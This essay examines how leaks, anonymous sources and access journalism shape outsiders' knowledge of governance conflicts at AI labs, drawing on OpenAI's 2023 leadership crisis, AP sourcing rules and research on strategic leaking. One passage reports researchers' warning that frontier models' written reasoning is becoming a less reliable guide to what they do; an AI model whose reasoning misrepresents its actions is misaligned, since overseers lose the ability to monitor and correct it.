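# How leaks and access journalism shape what outsiders know about conflicts inside AI labs

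## What outsiders can and cannot see of a conflict inside an AI lab

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Their internal disputes occasionally grow into governance crises, which are open struggles over who controls a lab or whether its own rules and safety commitments bind its leaders. The outcome matters to people outside the company because a lab has information about the abilities and dangers of its models that nobody else has. Thirteen current and former lab employees wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), that the labs then had only weak obligations to share such information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Outsiders therefore learn about these disputes mainly from the press, and reporters depend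 heavily on anonymous insiders.

The best-known case is the removal and return of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023. On Friday 17 November OpenAI's board announced that Altman was leaving and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would stand in for him. The remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, lost his position as board chair in the same announcement and resigned that day. Late on Sunday 19 November Microsoft, which had promised to invest $13 billion in OpenAI, said it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new research team. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, became interim chief executive on Monday 20 November, according to DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023). That Monday some 700 employees threatened to quit unless the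 board reinstated Altman, and Sutskever publicly withdrew his support for the decision to remove him. Gordon's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported that early on Wednesday 22 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

### The parties, and what keeps them quiet

The OpenAI board that dismissed the chief executive in 2023 was unusual. According to its announcement of the dismissal (OpenAI, 2023), it governed a nonprofit that oversaw the business, most of its members were independent, and the independent directors held no equity. Directors like these have no shares to lose by talking, but they have legal duties, and lawyers tend to advise saying little about a dismissal that may end in court. The company can also put pressure on directors. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI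 board members replaced*, reported Toner's account of a company lawyer who had tried what she regarded as intimidation.

The chief executive, by contrast, normally directs the company's press office and knows its investors personally, so silence on that side is more often a choice.

Senior researchers know the most about the models, but confidentiality agreements cover most of what they know. In an open letter, Hilton and colleagues complained that these agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them. They added that ordinary whistleblower protections were of limited use because they cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The letter's signatures are also some evidence of these constraints. Every signatory who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, and most of those who gave their names had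 already left the lab they were known for.

Money keeps a wider group of people quiet. Lab employees take much of their pay as equity, which vests, or becomes theirs, in stages. They may be able to sell it only when the company arranges a sale. Employees who harm the company's reputation lower the value of their own equity and may fear losing it altogether. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study from the whistleblower-support group AIWI, reports that Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Equity also gives staff a direct interest in how a crisis ends. When OpenAI's board acted in 2023, a share sale valuing the company at about $86 billion was pending.

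Investors and the cloud partners that supply computing power are sometimes the same firm, as Microsoft was for OpenAI. Contracts bind both to confidentiality, and they rarely gain from public doubt about a company they have funded. Government customers face the strictest rules when the work is classified. The legal scholar Pozen (2013) concluded in *The Leaky Leviathan*, a study of US government leaks, that almost any deliberate leak of classified material probably breaks at least one criminal statute. But he counted only about a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act, so the strictness of the law is a poor guide to how much officials talk.

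In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their open letter to the company's oversight bodies, that the handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They were parties to the dispute and had reason to present it this way. Such fear is harder to document than a contract, and outsiders can hardly test the claim because the people who could confirm it are the ones who would be afraid to speak.

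### How information gets out

Outsiders get most of what they know about a conflict inside an AI lab from official statements, on-the-record interviews, background briefings, leaked documents, resignation posts and sworn testimony.

An official statement has a known author, and lawyers have usually reviewed it. It tends to be reliable about what the company has done but to give little detail about why. The OpenAI board's announcement of 17 November 2023 named the directors and the interim chief executive. It explained the dismissal by saying that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Messages to staff can serve the same purpose when their writers expect the public to read them. When Altman came back, OpenAI published the notes that he and Taylor had addressed to employees, which announced a review of recent events and a non-voting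 board seat for Microsoft.

Someone who gives an interview under their own name risks their reputation on the account, and anyone who was present can contradict it. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that she repeated this to a jury two years later. Her consistency does not prove the claim, but by then it had been open to challenge for two years.

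In a briefing "on background", the reporter may publish the information but may describe the source only in general terms. Reporters accept this condition because they would often get no information otherwise. Pozen interviewed roughly two dozen current and former officials for his study. He would have preferred to interview them on the record, but found that few would discuss anything interesting that way. He conducted almost all the interviews on background, and conceded that it was awkward to study anonymous sources through anonymous sources.

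Leaked documents include memos, emails, chat messages and slides that someone inside passes to a reporter. During the weekend of Altman's removal, OpenAI told employees in writing that the cause was not "malfeasance", and Fortune (2023) had quoted the message by Monday. A leaked document shows what its writer told a particular audience on a particular day, but not whether the writer was telling the truth.

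People who leave a lab sometimes publish their reasons. Jan Leike, who had co-led the OpenAI team responsible for keeping highly capable AI under control, resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he said it had become clear that management would not give his team the resources it had promised. Brockman replied publicly within days. Dismissed employees can also publish their accounts, and the exchange may then take place in several channels at once. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded to the three dismissed researchers' letter with an internal memo and a public statement. A reader who has all three texts can see what each side chose to tell each audience.

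The sworn record consists of depositions, trial testimony and exhibits. Witnesses and companies produce it under legal compulsion, and the other side's lawyers can cross-examine the witnesses. The sworn record of November 2023 emerged in the spring of 2026, when a jury heard a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, who alleged that Altman and others had turned the charity towards profit without his knowledge. Jurors saw private texts in which Altman asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction and she answered "Sam this is very bad", as Fortune (2026) reported. The trial also showed the public the factions among staff and directors, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Such evidence emerges slowly, and only if somebody sues and the case gets far enough. It covers mainly what the lawyers on each side thought would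 help them. The jury found against Musk on his claims but did not decide whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

### Leaks, plants and access

Pozen found no settled definition of a leak among scholars or journalists. His working definition is a targeted disclosure by a government insider to a member of the media of information that law, policy or convention generally protects, made outside any formal process and with an expectation of anonymity. At an AI lab, the insider is an employee, director, investor or partner, and contracts provide most of the protection. A leak from a lab is therefore a disclosure of non-public information to a reporter by an insider who is not named and not openly authorised to give it.

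A plant reads like a leak, but the organisation's leaders have approved it. Pozen uses the word for unattributed disclosures that the president and his closest advisers make or direct. In a lab the equivalent would come from the chief executive or the board, perhaps through a communications consultant. The distinction assumes that everyone agrees who the leaders are, which is what the parties to a governance crisis are fighting about. For five days in November 2023, OpenAI's directors held formal authority while most of the staff demanded the return of the chief executive the directors had dismissed, so a disclosure approved by one camp was a leak to the other.

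A selective leak may be true in every detail, but someone chose it from a larger body of facts because it helps one side, as when an executive hands over three damaging messages from a thread of three hundred. Thomas (2017), in *Are leaks in the public interest?*, observed that governments value the flexibility such leaks give them even as they condemn leaking in general. He also separated leaking from whistleblowing, in which a person reports serious wrongdoing in good faith through authorised procedures and so qualifies for protection. A lab employee worried about a lawful but risky decision may have no such procedure, and may therefore go to a reporter.

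Access journalism depends on continued cooperation from powerful sources, who can withdraw it. Accountability reporting relies on documents, dissenters and outsiders, and goes ahead without the subject's cooperation if necessary. The contrast comes from Dean Starkman's work on the financial press before the 2008 crisis. CJR's editors wrote in *The right debate* (2014) that access reporting conveys what the powerful said and accountability reporting what they did. They also called access journalism useful and inevitable, and the label should not be taken as an insult, because only a reporter with access can report what a chief executive is planning. Covering one company for a long time does not amount to access. Reporters who cover only a single corporation rarely get to its leaders, according to interviews summarised in *When a biz reporter covers just one company* (Roush, 2026).

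### Four kinds of claim

Reports about lab conflicts usually combine several claims in one sentence, and some are much easier for outsiders to check than others. For example, the invented but typical sentence "The board fired him because he had misled it about weak safety checks" contains three claims: the board fired him, it did so for that reason, and the safety checks were weak. Good evidence that the board fired him doesn't support the other two claims.

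| Kind of claim | What it asserts | Example from OpenAI in 2023 | What an outsider can check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Something happened | The board voted to remove Altman | Company statements, later testimony |
| Position | Someone stood on a given side | Sutskever supported the removal, then recanted | Votes, signatures, posts under a person's own name |
| Motive | Someone acted for a given reason | The directors no longer trusted what Altman told them | Documents written before the act, testimony |
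| Condition | A model or process is safe, unsafe, sound or weak | OpenAI's formal safety processes were inadequate | Tests or records, for those whom the lab lets in |

Events are the easiest part of a conflict for outsiders to see. Several people witness them, they leave records, and a company cannot hide for long that it has changed its chief executive. Details may still take time to establish. OpenAI's announcement of Sam Altman's removal is dated 17 November, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the vote on the 16th.

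Outsiders can also find evidence of people's positions, but those positions change. According to the same account, Murati had expressed doubts about Altman's leadership to directors and helped to document his conduct before the vote. She then accepted the post of interim chief executive, and within days she was among the employees calling for his return. Depending on the day, a reporter could have accurately described her as a critic of Altman, the board's choice or a supporter of Altman. A claim about someone's position therefore needs a date and needs to make clear whether the person took it in private or in public.

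Outsiders cannot observe motives directly, and the people who know them best have the most to gain from describing them favorably. Four directors may also vote the same way for different reasons. Two months after the crisis, the law firm Foley (2024) still called the reasons for the clash "speculative and vague". Sutskever later testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). His testimony makes a sudden quarrel a less likely explanation for his vote, but it is one director's account of his own thinking, given two and a half years later.

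Officials often most want to know about conditions inside a lab, which are at least as hard to check as motives. The evidence is held internally, interpreting it takes technical skill, and well-informed insiders can honestly disagree about what it means. Korbak and colleagues warned in their letter that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, meaning that a model's written reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide to what the model was doing. An outsider needs access to the models to settle that, because a second source inside the lab may share the first one's judgement or have only heard it from a colleague. The three therefore pressed OpenAI to keep Altman's public promise of September 2026 to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

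Without such access, an outsider can sometimes still pick out a specific event from a broader claim about conditions at a lab. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* includes the allegation that Microsoft had tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, in India without the approval of the committee responsible, and that Altman had not told the board. Judging how dangerous the test was requires specialists with the data, but whether the committee had approved it could be checked against a record, since committees usually record their decisions and the dates they made them.

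## Reading the attribution: what rules on anonymous sources guarantee

When a source inside a lab asks for anonymity, the reporter replaces the source's name with a phrase such as "people familiar with the matter". The two usually negotiate that phrase, within limits set by the news organisation. A reader who knows how this works can learn something from the wording, though less than the rules seem to guarantee.

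### The terms on which sources talk

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose reports reach thousands of other outlets, publishes its rules in detail. AP's *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) defines four sets of terms:

- **On the record:** the reporter can use the information without caveats and quote the source by name.
- **Background:** the reporter can publish the information on terms negotiated with the source, usually without the name.
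- **Deep background:** the reporter can use the information but cannot attribute it to anyone, even anonymously.
- **Off the record:** the reporter cannot publish the information.

AP warns its staff that people can mean different things by these terms, and asks them to agree on the ground rules explicitly before the interview. A lab employee who has never dealt with the press might well say "off the record" and mean only "don't use my name".

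Information given off the record can still lead to a story. AP generally lets reporters take what they learn on any of these terms to other people and try to get it on the record. If an executive tells a reporter off the record that a board is about to split, and two engineers confirm it, the story will cite the engineers, and readers will have no way of knowing that it started with an executive.

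Deep background is even harder to detect because the information carries no attribution. That fits poorly with AP's instruction to attribute anything that someone could reasonably dispute. An unattributed sentence may describe something the reporter witnessed, summarise what comes later in the story, or contain information from someone who wanted no sign of a source in the story.

### What the rules require

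AP sets three conditions for using anonymous material. It must be information, not opinion or speculation, and vital to the report. The reporter must have no other way to get it. The source must be reliable and "in a position to have direct knowledge". This last condition was weaker in January 2009, when AP asked only that the source be in a position to have "accurate information", which could include someone who had heard about a meeting from a trustworthy colleague.

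A manager must also learn the source's name and approve the material before anyone uses it. AP routinely requires more than one source, with rare exceptions for an authoritative figure whose information is so detailed that its accuracy is beyond question. The story must explain why the source wanted anonymity and, where relevant, the source's motive for talking. It must also describe the source as fully as possible, not just as "a source."

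NPR, the American public radio network, puts more emphasis on the danger to the source. According to NPR's *Who said that?* (2025), only specific senior editors can approve anonymity, and they weigh openness with the audience against the harm the source could suffer. Its examples of sources at risk include people who fear losing their jobs or going to jail. A lab researcher bound by a confidentiality agreement would fit that description.

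Company press officers ask for anonymity too. AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, written by the agency's standards editor, says that paid spokespeople sometimes find it inconvenient to have their names attached even to official information. It urges reporters to push back, and to leave the information out if they have to. AP also tells its reporters to "object vigorously" when someone wants to brief a group of them on background. Unnamed spokespeople and background briefings both make it easy for a company's leaders to plant a story, so an unnamed source at a lab is not necessarily a dissenter.

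Newsrooms have also disagreed about whether to use anonymous sources. In a survey reported by AP (2005), about one in four of the newspapers that responded never allowed them. One editor said the paper would not use a source like Deep Throat, the FBI official Mark Felt, who secretly helped the Washington Post report on Watergate. The editor wanted to know "exactly what ax the source is grinding". These policies are two decades old, but they show why a newspaper's failure to report a story is weak evidence that the story is false, since the paper may have stricter rules about sources.

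Rules on anonymous sources are partly meant to protect trust in the news. AP's standards editor cited a Media Insight Project poll in which only 17 percent of Americans judged the news media very accurate. That figure covers the news media as a whole, so it doesn't measure how much of the distrust comes from anonymous sources.

Readers can check only a few of these rules. They can see how many sources a story cites, how it describes them and whether it gives a reason for anonymity, but not whether a manager approved a particular claim, whether the reporter tried to get it on the record, or whether two sources heard it from the same colleague.

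AP reporters must not write that a person declined to comment if the story quotes that person anonymously. So if an AP story reports that a director declined to comment, and the reporter followed the rule, the director is not one of the unnamed people quoted in it. AP's *Telling the Story* also requires reporters to make significant efforts to reach anyone they portray negatively, and to explain those efforts if they fail. If an AP story criticises an executive but contains neither a response nor an explanation, readers can reasonably wonder why. Other outlets may have different rules, so readers would need to check those before drawing the same inferences.

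### Taking the phrases apart

In *Deciphering clues in a news article to understand how it was reported*, written five days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, Willison (2023) went through the attributions in a New York Times article about the board's disputes. The table covers several phrases from that article and a few other common ones.

| Phrase | What a reader can take from it | What remains unknown |
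|---|---|---|
| "People familiar with the matter" | The reporter believes that at least two people know about it | How they know, and whose side they are on |
| "A person close to the chief executive" | The source has some tie to the chief executive, and probably some sympathy | Whether the source witnessed anything, or is speaking on the chief executive's behalf |
| "A person briefed on the meeting" | Someone told the source about the meeting | Who told them, how soon afterwards, and for what purpose |
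| "A person involved in the conversations" | The source has firsthand knowledge of at least some of them | Which ones, and what the source wanted from them |
| "Three people who were on the call" | All three have firsthand knowledge | Whether all three were on the same side |
| "According to an email viewed by the newspaper" | The reporter saw a document | Who showed it to the reporter, and what the rest of the thread contained |

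"Familiar with" is the loosest of these. Willison takes it to mean that the reporter has good reason to find the sources credible, because they probably heard about the event from people directly involved. That is a fair reading, but it lets the phrase cover hearsay. The Times cited "two people familiar with the exchange" when it reported that Greg Brockman's wife, Anna, had urged Ilya Sutskever to reverse course. The two could have been in the room or heard about it later from someone who was.

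It also matters what the sources are familiar with. Many people can know what happened at a meeting, but some reports of the crisis cited people "familiar with the board's thinking". Because nobody can observe thinking, the information must have come originally from a director, even if a lawyer or friend passed it on, so the reader is usually getting the directors' own account of their motives. That account may be honest, but a second person familiar with the same thinking adds little to it.

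A source who was present may still have taken a side. The Times reported that OpenAI executives confronted the remaining directors on a video call hours after the dismissal, "according to three people who were on the call". Willison concluded that three participants had talked to the reporters and that their accounts matched. Their presence is good evidence that the confrontation took place. But the wording fits three executives just as well as a mix of executives and directors, which matters to a reader judging how well the directors answered.

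Readers can also miscount the sources in a story. The Times cited "two people familiar with the board's deliberations" for Sutskever's decision to side against Altman. Later it cited "the two people familiar with the board's deliberations" for the directors' failure to agree on a new colleague after vetting four candidates. The word "the" indicates that these were the same two people, not four different sources. Willison notes that confirmation is best when the sources do not know each other, which is hard to achieve when the subject is a board of six people.

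Even a named source may confirm less than a reader expects. Three people familiar with the matter told the Times that the researchers who later founded Anthropic had first gone to OpenAI's board to try to push Altman out. An Anthropic spokeswoman, Sally Aldous, responded that the co-founders had negotiated their exit on "mutually agreeable terms". Willison thought this at least partially confirmed the story. Her statement confirms that the founders negotiated their departure, which few people would have doubted, but it doesn't address whether they tried to remove Altman, so that claim still rests on the three unnamed people.

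The Times article opened by stating, without attribution, that Altman and the board had been "bickering for more than a year". As Willison points out, the rest of the article has to support this claim. A reader who wants to rely on an opening like this should look for later sentences that establish both the bickering and how long it lasted, and check who their sources were.

### Whether a quiet attribution signals confidence

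In April 2026, a reader asked Ronan Farrow about the wording of an attribution in his recent New Yorker investigation of Altman with Andrew Marantz. The two had spoken with over a hundred people, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. In the passage, Altman reportedly told Mira Murati that his allies were "going all out" to damage her reputation. The article attributed this to "someone with knowledge of the conversation" in the middle of the sentence and said in parentheses that Altman did not remember it. The reader wondered whether the unobtrusive attribution meant that Farrow and Marantz were confident in the claim, perhaps because they had unpublished corroboration, and whether the parentheses meant that they gave less weight to Altman's response. The reader also suggested that both choices might just be a matter of prose rhythm.

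Farrow wrote in the same discussion that the authors had chosen every word carefully, and that the first closing meeting, a final review of the text, had lasted nearly eight hours. He added that there was "more out there on that subject than is explicitly on the page". This supports the idea that investigative reporters often know more than they print, but it doesn't help readers tell which sentences have extra evidence behind them.

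The placement of an attribution is a poor guide to the level of confidence in the information. AP tells its reporters to put the attribution just before or just after the information, in the same sentence, so an inconspicuous attribution can be routine. The New Yorker has its own style, and a reader who does not know it cannot reliably infer confidence from the word order.

The content of the attribution is more useful. "Someone" means one person, and "with knowledge of" could describe a participant or somebody who heard about the conversation later. If two people talk alone and one does not remember the conversation, any account of it probably began with the other. Several sources could repeat that account without making it any stronger. In his response, Altman neither confirmed nor denied the claim.

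Quoted dialogue also needs careful reading. The same article reported a heated exchange between Altman and two colleagues, Dario and Daniela Amodei, who later helped found Anthropic. It quoted some of the exchange word for word, citing "one person briefed on the exchange". Someone who was briefed may have received an excellent account, but probably did not hear the words spoken. Altman said he remembered the exchange somewhat differently.

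### How the rules failed: AP's report on missiles in Poland

On 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian missile attack on Ukraine, an explosion killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. AP sent an alert in which a "senior U.S. intelligence official" blamed Russian missiles. Poland belongs to NATO, so a deliberate Russian attack could have led to a collective military response. The next day AP issued a correction, saying that the missiles were Russian-made but that Ukraine had most likely fired them in self-defence. Fox News reproduced the correction in *Associated Press issues correction after reporting Russian missiles killed two people* (2022).

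The editors had taken less than ten minutes to publish the claim. Tani's *AP fired a reporter after a dangerous blunder* reconstructs the decision from messages on Slack, AP's internal chat system. At 1:32 pm James LaPorta, a national security reporter, passed on the tip and described his source as an official "vetted by Ron Nixon", an AP vice president. An editor asked whether AP could send an alert or needed confirmation from another source. LaPorta answered that the decision was above his pay grade. He said he was at a doctor's appointment and had passed on everything he knew. Another editor decided to publish, and the alert went out at 1:41.

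AP already had rules that should have prevented this, including one that required a manager to approve the material. But the editors misunderstood the word "vetted" in LaPorta's message and thought Nixon had approved the source for this story. Nixon had approved the same source for earlier stories but knew nothing about this tip.

AP also normally required a second source, but Tani found no sign that the editors looked for one before they sent the alert. The rule had an exception for authoritative and highly detailed information, which could hardly apply to a short tip from a reporter who knew nothing more. The official's rank seems to have reassured people anyway. Outside the Beltway's *AP fires reporter for reporting* quoted part of a remark to the effect that no "intelligence official would be wrong on this".

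A second source might not have helped. Later that day AP (2022) updated the story to say that "a second person" had confirmed that "apparent Russian missiles" had struck Poland, but the story was still wrong. AP did not describe the second person, although its rules call for a description that establishes credibility. The wording was also ambiguous, because a "Russian missile" can be one that Russia fired or one that Russia made. Both people may have been relying on the same early assessment.

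The requirement for direct knowledge was also in force, and The Washington Post's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland* quoted it that week. But an intelligence official can know directly what colleagues believe without knowing who launched a missile. Tani thought the tip may have been a true account of what senior officials believed in the first minutes. Similarly, a lab employee may accurately report that the safety team thinks a model is dangerous, but the team may be mistaken.

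Readers could easily have noticed only one of the broken rules, the requirement to explain why a source is anonymous. The first report gave no reason, according to Bauder (2022), in *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error*. AP later added that the official had asked for anonymity because the situation was sensitive, which is true of almost any important story and reveals nothing about the source. When three US officials contradicted the original claim, AP (2022) explained that they "were not authorized to discuss the matter publicly". That is more informative because it suggests a leak rather than a plant. But a reporter may have only the source's word for it, and an official whose boss has quietly encouraged a disclosure may still lack permission to speak publicly.

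A careful reader of the first alert could have noticed that everything about Russia's role came from one official, that AP did not explain how the official knew this, and that the Polish government had not confirmed it. The reader could also have distinguished the explosion and the deaths, which were real, from the claim about who was responsible.

AP dismissed LaPorta the following Monday, and outsiders had to rely on anonymous sources to work out what had happened inside the agency. The first reports, in the Daily Beast and the Washington Post, relied on AP insiders and placed the blame on him. LaPorta said AP had ordered him not to comment. The Slack messages Tani published showed that responsibility was more widely shared, because LaPorta had not written that Nixon had approved this story and had left the decision to his editors. AP's spokesperson said the agency did not base dismissals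 on isolated incidents, but did not identify any other incidents.

Bauder, AP's own media writer, cited "people at the AP familiar with the decision" for the reason LaPorta was dismissed. As the rule requires, he explained that they wanted anonymity to discuss personnel matters and internal operations. His readers still could not tell whether these people had helped publish the alert and so had something to gain from blaming LaPorta.

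## Asking why the source talked: research on strategic leaking

Once readers have a sense of what an unnamed source could know, they still have to ask what the source wanted. The motive affects which facts the source shared and which they withheld, but it doesn't settle whether a statement is true, since a resentful engineer may be right about a safety test. Most research on strategic leaking concerns governments, and only some of it applies to private companies.

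### Six reasons to leak

Stephen Hess, who studied government and the press at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, sorted leaks by motive in a 1984 book. The table lists his six types, which he described again in a later book, excerpted in Adweek as *Why Do Leakers Leak?* The lab examples are hypothetical.

| Type | What the leaker wants | Hypothetical example at a lab |
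|---|---|---|
| Ego | To feel important | An assistant tells a reporter about a shouting match between two executives |
| Goodwill | Credit with a reporter, for use later | A product manager passes on the launch date of another team's model |
| Policy | To win or block a decision | A researcher hands over a slide on failed safety tests a week before the release decision |
| Animus | To embarrass someone | An executive who lost a reorganisation describes a rival's outbursts |
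| Trial balloon | To see how people react to a proposal | Someone reveals that the company may abolish its nonprofit board |
| Whistleblowing | To expose a wrong that internal channels have not corrected | An engineer reveals that managers skipped a review the company had promised in public |

Hess believed ego was the most frequent motive for leaking, though perhaps not for the major leaks. He observed that assistants like to tell and embellish stories of struggle among their superiors. So an exaggerated story about feuding executives may not be part of anyone's plan. Pozen notes that former officials and scholars give policy leaks a larger role.

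Hess thought that someone who leaks a proposal as a trial balloon, supposedly to test the reaction, more likely wants it defeated. Supporters have usually invested too much in a proposal to risk it in the press, and opposition is easier to stir up than support. If a newspaper reports that a lab "is considering" a military contract, the source may well be someone who hopes to stop it.

These motives often overlap. According to Hess, people who hold grudges against each other also tend to disagree about policy, so a researcher who thinks a release is dangerous may also dislike the executive behind it. Readers can rarely tell the two motives apart, and often they don't need to, because either one would lead the researcher to leave out whatever helps the executive.

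Pozen added several types of leak. Factions inside an organisation leak against each other. People also make counter-leaks in response to an earlier disclosure, so it helps to know what had appeared in the press the day before. Some people leak by accident. Other stories look like leaks, but a reporter pieced them together from public material, so an executive's search for a leaker is poor evidence that anyone leaked.

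In *On administration leaks*, Hess (2017) described the disclosures of the first weeks of Donald Trump's presidency as almost a war between the civil service and the president, and said they did not really fit any of his own categories. A governance crisis at a lab can look similar, since the leakers may care less about any one policy than about who will end up in charge.

### Why leaders might tolerate leaks

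Pozen examines why the US government so rarely prosecutes leakers despite its strict laws. Fewer than 0.3 percent of leaks led to an indictment, even counting only those that intelligence agencies are known to have referred to the Justice Department or that officials otherwise documented publicly.

The usual explanation is that leakers are hard to catch, and hard to try without revealing more secrets. Pozen thought this explanation was incomplete. Agencies can discipline employees without a trial, but when he filed Freedom of Information Act requests, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the departments of Energy, State and the Treasury found no record of doing so for a suspected media leak. In 2000 Congress passed a bill that would have made it a crime to knowingly disclose any classified information, but President Clinton vetoed it.

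Pozen's own explanation, which has three steps, is that leaders gain from a permissive culture. First, leaders want to release information anonymously themselves. A plant lets the White House test a proposal, send a message to a foreign government or explain a secret policy, and still deny having done so. Pozen's example is the CIA's drone campaign in Yemen, whose existence was classified. Unnamed officials described it to reporters, and some added that the Yemeni government had consented. If the White House approved this, as Pozen assumes for the sake of argument, it defended the campaign in public without having to answer questions about it.

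The second step is that plants work only while the audience cannot be sure they are plants, so, in Pozen's phrase, "plants need to be watered with leaks". If prosecutors went after every unauthorised leaker, readers would soon conclude that any unpunished disclosure had official approval and would discount it as propaganda.

Third, many disclosures fall between a leak and a plant, and Pozen calls these "pleaks". A typical pleak comes from a senior official whose agency tolerates regular talks with a reporter but has not cleared what the official says in them. Pozen places a disclosure on this spectrum by asking how close the speaker is to the president, how well the disclosure fits what the president wants, and how likely the president would have been to let that person release it in that way. Investigating pleaks is awkward for leaders because the investigation may lead back to them.

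Pozen saw support for his theory in the Obama administration, which brought eight criminal cases against leakers, far more than any earlier administration. Critics then began to examine every anonymous "senior administration official" for signs of hypocrisy. That fits the theory, but the evidence comes from only one administration.

Rahul Sagar, a political scientist, accepted much of the account of plants and pleaks but doubted that leaders choose to tolerate real leaks. He argued in *Creaky Leviathan* that astute observers can often recognise a plant by asking whose interests it serves. If so, letting real leakers go unpunished does little to disguise plants. He attributed weak enforcement to practical limits. If the Justice Department routinely subpoenaed reporters, leakers would take their material to publishers abroad. Lie detectors are unreliable, and news organisations and civil liberties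 groups make any crackdown politically damaging. He also thought that nobody could add up the harms and benefits of the whole system, because much of the damage stays secret.

Asking who benefits from a leak gives readers of lab news a list of suspects, but it doesn't establish which of them was the source. Sagar cites Senator John McCain and several commentators who had concluded that the White House was behind the drone stories. They had good reasons, but McCain was a political opponent of the president, and Sagar offers no confirmation that they were right. Similarly, a story that helps a lab's chief executive may come from the executive's office, from an admiring engineer who asked nobody's permission, or from an investor worried about the share price. The list is still useful, because a report that hurts the only people who could have known its contents is less likely to be a plant.

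### Who leaks, and how well leaks predict events

In the mid-1980s Martin Linsky of Harvard led a survey of current and former senior US officials and a few members of Congress. Half of those approached responded. According to Pozen, 42 percent said they had at least once felt it appropriate to leak information to the press. Linsky's team treated this as an admission of leaking and thought the true share was higher. Time magazine reported the figure as the share who had actually given reporters confidential information, which is slightly different. It also reported that 78 percent gave countering false or misleading information as a reason. The survey is good evidence that leaking was ordinary among senior officials, but much weaker evidence of their motives, since few officials would tell a researcher that they had acted out of spite.

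Journalists and insiders have long maintained that senior officials leak most, because they meet reporters regularly and have newsworthy information, while career staff have little to gain. Alaimo (2016), in *Which government officials leak unauthorized information to the press in Washington?*, tested part of this belief at the US Treasury. In 2013 she interviewed political appointees and civil servants who had worked in the department's public affairs office under George W. Bush or Barack Obama, as well as reporters who had dealt with them. She found that appointees and civil servants leaked unauthorised information that did not serve the president at roughly the same rate. Senior officials may still leak more overall, because this finding excludes disclosures that help the president, and appointees may supply more of those. The officials she interviewed also dealt with reporters as part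 of their jobs, so they may not resemble other staff. Still, her results are a reason not to assume that a damaging leak from a lab came from the rank and file.

Few studies can check leaks against what happened next. Ehrmann, Gnan and Rieder (2023), in *Anonymous Eurosystem leaks*, could do so because central banks announce decisions on a schedule. They collected 368 leaks from unnamed insiders at the European Central Bank (ECB) and the euro area's national central banks between 2002 and 2021. Leaks were more frequent when policy was more controversial. In the 35 minutes around a leak, market interest rates moved 60 to 95 percent more than normal, and 15 to 30 percent more than around public statements by members of the ECB's Governing Council. Those named statements tended to bring market rates closer to the eventual decision, but the leaks usually did not. Ehrmann and colleagues concluded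 that the leaks probably reflected minority views and that investors would do well to ignore most of them.

Trade negotiations show a similar pattern. Castle and Pelc (2019), in *The Causes and Effects of Leaks in International Negotiations*, assembled 120 leaks from 2006 to 2015 and found that most served people who wanted to limit the commitments their side had made. They also found that a text from talks between Canada and the European Union drew more negative press coverage when someone leaked it than when officials released it. Readers of a leaked lab memo can correct for this by imagining the same words in a company blog post.

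Both studies suggest that people who are losing an internal argument have the strongest reason to leak it. A report that "researchers are alarmed" about a coming release may therefore describe a real disagreement accurately but poorly predict what the lab will do. The Eurosystem study measured whether leaks predicted the decision, not whether the leakers were right, so an outvoted researcher can still be right about a danger.

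Companies also shape the news through official announcements. In *Who Writes the News?*, Kenneth Ahern and Denis Sosyura (2014) studied companies that were negotiating to buy another firm with their own shares. Between the start of talks and their public announcement, these buyers originated substantially more news stories. Their share prices rose briefly, just as the two sides were settling how many shares the buyer would hand over, and the rise substantially affected the takeover price. The buyers used press releases, not anonymous insiders, but the study is the most direct evidence that private firms time their news for money. A lab that is about to raise funds or let staff sell shares has a similar incentive.

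### What carries over to a private lab

Pozen wrote about national security and said only that some of his arguments may apply to other kinds of institution. The motives on Hess's list surely apply to AI labs, since people can be vain or hold grudges wherever they work. The idea of a pleak surely applies too, since it fits a lab vice president who talks to a reporter every week with the chief executive's knowledge but without a script.

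The argument about tolerance applies less easily to AI labs. The Mercatus Center's *Trump's War on Leaks Might Bring More Chaos, Not Less*, a commentary on Pozen's theory, remarks that the federal government has not acted to stop leaks in the way the private sector has. A company can dismiss a suspected leaker without proving a crime, it has fewer people to question, and press freedom groups are less likely to object. Pozen's reasoning then implies that the more strictly a lab punishes leakers, the larger the share of its remaining anonymous disclosures that its leaders have probably approved. Former employees and outside investors complicate this, because they are harder to punish and may keep talking after current staff stop.

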